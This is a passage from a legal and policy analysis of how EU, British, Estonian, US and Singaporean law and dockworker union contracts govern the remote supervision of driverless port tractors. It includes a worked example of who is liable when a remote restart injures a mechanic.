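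Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that machines will have no equivalent AI-specific rules in the meantime. EUROGIP points out that the general safety requirements still apply in full. Both are right, because a tractor in mixed traffic will have to detect people from January 2027, but binding rules on matters such as the data used to train its detector will come later. The same amendment postpones the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products to the same date in 2028, so the transfer itself is not the main cause of the delay.

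The new requirements should help supervisors in some ways, because the Commission has to include the AI Act's rules on human oversight, event logs and the reporting of serious incidents. But it does not have to include Article 26 of that Act, which requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A port could therefore get a better console without any new duty to train the person who uses it, unless other workplace law imposes one.

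The Regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) interprets this as covering any machine that uses machine learning for a safety function. The wording seems narrower, because a detector that stops learning before delivery does not obviously evolve, although each software update may change it. Ordinary devices for detecting people need an outside assessment only if the manufacturer has not fully applied the harmonised standards, so suppliers have an incentive to argue that their detectors are ordinary devices.

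### Manufacturers, software suppliers and terminals

A driverless tractor often combines one company's vehicle with another's driving system and a third's fleet software. The Regulation treats a company as the manufacturer if it makes a machine, or has it designed or made, and markets it under its own name. Software that performs a safety function counts as a safety component when sold separately, so its supplier has a manufacturer's duties for that software even if it made none of the vehicle's hardware.

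A terminal can also become a manufacturer if it builds a machine for its own use. The definition of a machine includes several machines arranged and controlled to function as a whole, so a port that joins tractors, cranes and fleet software in this way without appointing an integrator may have made a new machine and may have to assess the risks of the combination. Ports of Auckland carried the integration risk under its contract. An EU port in that position might also be legally responsible for the machine.

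Responsibility can also shift later, because whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that makes certain new protective measures necessary. A supplier's planned update would normally not count, but a terminal that wrote its own software to restart 30 tractors with one button could well be making a substantial modification.

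Manufacturers do not have to employ the supervisors. Article 5 of the EU Machinery Regulation lets each member state make rules to protect workers who install or use machines, as long as those rules do not lead to changes to the machines that conflict with the Regulation. The Netherlands, for example, could require trained supervisors at its terminals, but not a console that conflicts with EU design rules. EU workplace health and safety law already requires employers to assess risks and train their staff.

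### The older Directive and the approval at Muuga

Until 20 January 2027, driverless tractors fall under the Machinery Directive of 2006, which does not define a supervisor or autonomous mobile machinery. Manufacturers have had to apply its general requirements to vehicles it was not written for. To apply them to Fernride's tractor, TÜV SÜD partly used IEC 62443, a cybersecurity standard for industrial control systems, alongside its review of functional safety.

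Terminals can keep older vehicles when the Directive ends. Dealers can still sell machines that were lawfully on the EU market before the changeover, and certificates from outside assessors remain valid until they expire. That includes Embotech's certificate, which, according to EVMagz, covers driverless operation in gated industrial sites. But each tractor first placed on the market after the changeover has to meet the new Regulation, and it is less clear how far an old certificate will help. This matters for Maasvlakte II, which expects to complete its fleet in early 2027.

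TÜV SÜD certified the design of the tractors at Muuga under the Directive, while the Estonian Transport Administration probably approved their use in traffic. HHLA did not publish the conditions of the Estonian approval or name the law behind it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency required one supervisor for three tractors or merely accepted Fernride's plan.

The agency's procedure for testing automated vehicles gives some idea of what it may have examined. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Estonia*, a page last updated in July 2024, the country had no legal framework for such tests and no document describing how to apply. In practice, an application had four steps:

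1. The manufacturer sent the agency documents about the vehicle.
2. The agency inspected the vehicle and checked it against the requirements for its category.
3. The vehicle showed in a closed area that its automated system worked safely.
4. The vehicle drove in traffic on the route where the tests would take place.

The permit took two to three months to obtain and had no expiry date. The vehicle needed a black box, and its operator had to report accidents, but not results or near misses. This process is a reasonable way to check a vehicle before a trial but a weak way to control later changes, because without an expiry date the agency has no fixed occasion to ask how many vehicles each person now supervises.

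Estonian officials have relied on the idea that every test vehicle still has a driver. In 2017, the Estonian Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications' *Estonia Allowing a Number of Self-Driving Cars on the Streets Starting Today* set the condition that a driver, on board or remote, is responsible for the vehicle and takes control if necessary. In ERR News' *Self-driving vehicle testing goes on, though legislation not yet formulated*, Jürgo Vahtra of the transport agency says that the Traffic Act allows for a driver who influences the controls without being in the seat. This approach suits one person driving one vehicle remotely better than one person supervising three tractors that drive themselves.

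Kristen Michal, then the climate minister, told the broadcaster that the law did not yet specify what conditions a remote operator must meet, or whether that person controls the vehicle or only monitors it. The agency also reported that test vehicles had occasionally failed to stop by themselves after losing their connection. Road law may not have applied inside the terminal at all. The Traffic Act, published in Riigi Teataja, the state gazette, mainly governs traffic on Estonia's roads, with some rules for off-road vehicles.

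### British ports and the 1974 Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a system for authorising vehicles to drive themselves on public roads. It makes an authorised company responsible for how each vehicle drives, and provides for licensed operators to oversee journeys with nobody in charge on board. British traffic law defines a road as a highway or any other road to which the public has access. Container terminals admit only people with business there, so their lanes normally fall outside the Act.

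Whether a lane in a port legally counts as a road depends on who actually uses it, and a "private" sign is not decisive. A lane on the port estate that leads to a public café may count as a road even if the port owns it. A tractor that leaves the terminal to reach a warehouse may therefore need authorisation for part of its trip. Zenzic's *CAM Legal Landscape* (2026), a guide by the law firm Burges Salmon, warns against assuming that requirements for public roads apply in the same way on private land.

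The main law inside the terminal is the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. It divides responsibility among everyone whose work can make driverless vehicles dangerous, although it does not mention such vehicles. The first two columns of the table follow Zenzic's summary, and the third applies them to supervision.

| Section | Who has the duty | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Employer, towards its own staff | Train supervisors, and give them breaks and a workable number of vehicles |
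| 3 | Employer, towards others its work affects | Protect visiting hauliers and contractors' mechanics |
| 4 | Whoever controls the premises | Keep lanes, crossings and equipment safe |
| 6 | Designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers | Test the vehicle and explain its limits to the terminal |
| 7 and 8 | Employees | Take reasonable care, and follow the restart procedure |

More than one organisation can be in breach over the same event. A supplier that provides the supervisors has duties as their employer, but the terminal still has its own duties towards the people in its lanes.

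Most of these duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase the Court of Appeal explained in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. An employer has to weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may leave out a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The employer must therefore take the precaution even when the sacrifice equals or somewhat exceeds the benefit of reducing the risk.

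Suppose mechanics often cross a lane at a blind corner, and a fixed camera would let the supervisor check the corner before each restart. The camera is cheap and the possible injury is severe, so a port would struggle to justify leaving it out. Hiring a separate supervisor for each of 34 tractors would cost far more, and those supervisors still could not react in time when someone stepped out. A court might well accept that the port didn't need them, provided that the tractors could stop by themselves.

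A port can break the law before anyone gets hurt, since the offence is failing to control the risk. Zenzic explains that the prosecution must first establish an actual or potential material risk of harm, and the defendant must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it did what was reasonably practicable. This "reverse burden" makes a port's records valuable. If a terminal moved from four tractors per supervisor to eight after drills and measured waits, it could use those results in its defence, but it would have no such evidence if it had copied the ratio from a sales brochure.

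Employees' duties under section 7 of the 1974 Act should be applied with some caution. Zenzic thinks the section could make workers aware that they may be personally liable if, for example, they deliberately ignore their training around automated vehicles. Personal liability is fair for deliberate acts, but much less fair for a supervisor who has 20 requests an hour and misses a mechanic on a poor camera image. Social Europe's article argues that those who design, make and deploy the technology should be accountable, and the Act gives prosecutors many ways to hold them accountable.

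British product law still follows the older EU Directive, through regulations made in 2008. On 25 February 2026 the government published its response to a call for evidence on machinery, and Zenzic notes an intention to realign with EU law. British buyers may get the EU's supervisory function before any realignment, because suppliers won't want to make two versions of a tractor. Northern Ireland is a separate case because it remains aligned with EU rules after Brexit.

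### The United States and Singapore

The US has no federal rule specifically for supervisors of driverless vehicles on private land at terminals. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 still applies, and its general duty clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm to their employees. OSHA's marine terminal rules also allow only people the employer has found competent, by training or experience, to operate power-driven vehicles. This requirement clearly covers remote drivers, but it is debatable whether it covers someone who only approves restarts.

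The burden of proof differs sharply from Britain's. When an employer contests a citation under the general duty clause, the government has to prove that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. With so little public data on supervision ratios, the government could struggle to prove that a 1:8 ratio is a recognised hazard. This would be easier if a terminal's own supervisors had complained in writing that they could not keep up.

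OSHA can cite more than one employer at a shared site. Its enforcement policy distinguishes between employers that create a hazard, those that expose their own workers to it, those responsible for correcting it, and those that have general control of the site. A terminal operator that hires a supplier to supervise its tractors may still be the controlling employer, which must take reasonable care to find and prevent violations.

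Singapore's Workplace Safety and Health Act 2006 is closer to the British model. It places duties on workplace occupiers, employers and principals (those who engage contractors). These duties also apply so far as is reasonably practicable. The occupier must make the premises and machinery safe for everyone on site, including people who work for someone else. A principal must take reasonable steps to ensure that a contractor has the expertise for the work and has taken adequate precautions. A terminal that buys remote supervision as a service would therefore have to look into the supplier's training and staffing before signing, and the contract would not remove the terminal's duties as occupier.

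### What dockworkers' contracts add

Safety law rarely specifies how many people an employer must put on a shift. Unions can negotiate that number directly, partly for safety but often more to protect jobs.

On the US East and Gulf coasts, the current contract between the ILA and the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance, runs from October 2024 to September 2030. It keeps the earlier contract's ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, which that contract defined as equipment "devoid of human interaction". Employers can introduce semi-automated equipment only after the two sides agree on workforce protections and staffing levels.

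Employers and the union could dispute how the definition applies to driverless tractors. A person who watches eight tractors and restarts them when they stop interacts with them, so an employer could call them semi-automated. The union could reply that a tractor which works for hours without help is devoid of human interaction for most of the shift. Even if the employer won that argument, it would need an agreement on staffing. A supplier's promise of one supervisor for eight tractors is therefore of little use to an East Coast terminal until the union accepts that ratio.

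The union's main aim is to protect its members' work. In a joint statement announcing their deal in January 2025, the two sides said it protected existing jobs and created a framework for technology that would make ports safer and more efficient and increase their capacity. These aims can conflict. A staffing level that protects jobs may require supervisors who add little safety, such as a second person watching for pedestrians whom neither supervisor could save.

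In Australia, the Maritime Union of Australia is campaigning against automated trucks at DP World's four container terminals. The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* reports that the union fears the loss of up to a thousand jobs, about 60% of the company's dockworkers. The union also argues that DP World is planning the change without proper rules or government oversight. According to a report prepared with the union by CICTAR, a tax justice group, wages have fallen from about half of the company's Australian revenue to about a third since 2019. The article includes no reply from DP World. Operators elsewhere usually say they automate for safety, lower handling costs and steadier performance.

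The union wants a 28-hour week without loss of pay for members whose jobs automation puts at risk. The demand isn't specific to supervisors, but it would raise the cost of supervision. Staffing one control-room post around the clock takes six people at 28 hours a week, compared with 4.2 at 40 hours. For 100 trucks at 1:4, a terminal would need 150 supervisors instead of 105, before holidays and sickness. The shorter week would preserve some jobs, but it would also strengthen the employer's incentive to move to 1:8, which would need only 78 people at 28 hours.

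Shorter hours might help supervisors stay alert, but only if the union also negotiated the length of shifts and breaks, because 28 hours could mean four seven-hour shifts or two fourteen-hour shifts. The union also complains that DP World is testing an algorithm to make rostering decisions, which administrative staff normally make. If such software also assigned supervisors, the union and the company would need to agree on limits it could not override, such as rest between night shifts and cover during breaks.

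The union cannot legally strike until its contract expires in 2028. CICTAR wants the government to change the Fair Work Act, Australia's main employment law, so that workers can bargain over how employers introduce new technology. An early agreement would suit both sides in one respect, because planning the control room and its training costs less before the trucks arrive. Employers reasonably worry about fixing staff numbers for six years while the vehicles improve. An agreement could instead set a starting ratio and let it change once both sides have seen the results of an agreed trial.

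Training is easier to compromise on, because terminals need supervisors who know their cranes, lanes and working practices, and truck drivers need a way into the new jobs. A contract can reserve supervisor posts for existing staff, with paid training and regular practice. It should also provide for staff who can't or don't want to work at a screen, because there will be far fewer supervisor posts than driving jobs.

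In a labour agreement, the clause that gives staff authority to stop work may be the most useful one for safety, and employers give up little by granting it. British employment law protects employees from punishment if they leave a place where they reasonably believe there is serious and imminent danger. That protects a lasher who walks away from an erratic tractor, but it does not clearly cover a supervisor who is in no danger and halts 30 tractors while a ship is waiting. An agreement can give supervisors and yard attendants that authority, forbid discipline for stops made in good faith, and name who may restart the fleet. Employers may fear that staff will use stops as a bargaining tool. A joint review after each stop would reveal such misuse without making staff hesitate to halt the vehicles.

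### A restart from another country

Suppose a British terminal buys tractors with remote supervision included, and the supplier's operator works in Germany. One night a tractor stops with a fault, and a mechanic from a maintenance contractor steps between it and its trailer. The operator sees an empty lane on the front camera, assumes a false alarm and restarts the tractor, which crushes the mechanic's leg.

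A British prosecutor would look first at the terminal, because it runs the site and section 3 requires it to protect people who are not its employees. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), the House of Lords upheld a chemical company's conviction after a contractor's employee was burned while repairing a tank at its plant. The repair was part of the company's own undertaking, so the company could not leave safety entirely to the contractor. A terminal that has a supplier supervise its tractors would have trouble arguing that the supervision was not part of its own undertaking.

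The mechanic's employer had to give the mechanic a safe way of working. The supplier has duties for the equipment it supplied, and arguably also as an employer whose work affects people at the port. The operator made the immediate mistake but works outside Britain, so a personal prosecution under the 1974 Act is doubtful. Responsibility depends on why the restart was possible, and more than one party could be responsible.

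| What investigators find | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|
| The console allowed a start with no view of the space behind the tractor | The manufacturer of the tractor or remote system |
| The operator had the view but skipped an agreed check | The supplier, as the operator's employer |
| Nobody had to tell the remote desk that a mechanic was entering the lane | The terminal operator |
| The mechanic had never learned how to immobilise the tractor | The maintenance contractor |
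| The terminal had added its own software to bypass a check | The terminal operator |

Separately from any prosecution, the mechanic could seek compensation by suing the terminal for failing to take reasonable care of a lawful visitor, the supplier for its operator's negligence, and the maintenance contractor as employer. British courts would normally apply the law of the place where the injury happened, even though the operator pressed the button in Germany. Collecting the money from Germany could be harder. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments covers injury claims when the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment, but the supplier could argue that the act took place in Germany.

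The mechanic may therefore find it simpler to sue the terminal, which could then try to recover the money from the supplier under their contract. An indemnity helps only if the supplier or its insurer can pay. It also covers only compensation, so the terminal can still be prosecuted for its own failings.

If the port were in Rotterdam and the tractor came onto the market after 20 January 2027, investigators could apply a more precise test from section 3.2.4 of the Regulation. The supplier would have to show that its system let the tractor start only when the supervisor could see its movement and working area and the protective devices were operational. One front camera would probably not be enough for a tractor with a trailer. The design rules apply wherever the supervisor sits, and the Regulation doesn't require that person to be in the same country, or even in the EU.

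In the United States, OSHA could cite the terminal or the maintenance contractor, but the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covers work done in US workplaces and would not apply to the operator working abroad. A mechanic covered by the federal law on longshore workers' compensation could claim compensation from the employer without proving fault. The law generally bars the mechanic from suing the employer for negligence but allows a suit against the supplier. In Singapore, investigators would probably start with the terminal, as occupier and as the principal that engaged both contractors.

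Getting evidence could be a problem in any country, because the supplier may hold the video, the commands and the operator's work records on servers abroad. The EU Regulation requires a machine to identify its safety software and keep evidence of interventions in it. That would help to show whether someone had changed a check, but not what the operator saw. A port should therefore have a contractual right to its own copy of the images and commands from every restart. The recordings will often show identifiable workers, so data protection law also applies, and under British law the port and supplier have to settle which of them decides how to use the footage.

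The contract should also require the supplier's system to refuse a remote start until someone on site has confirmed that people are clear.
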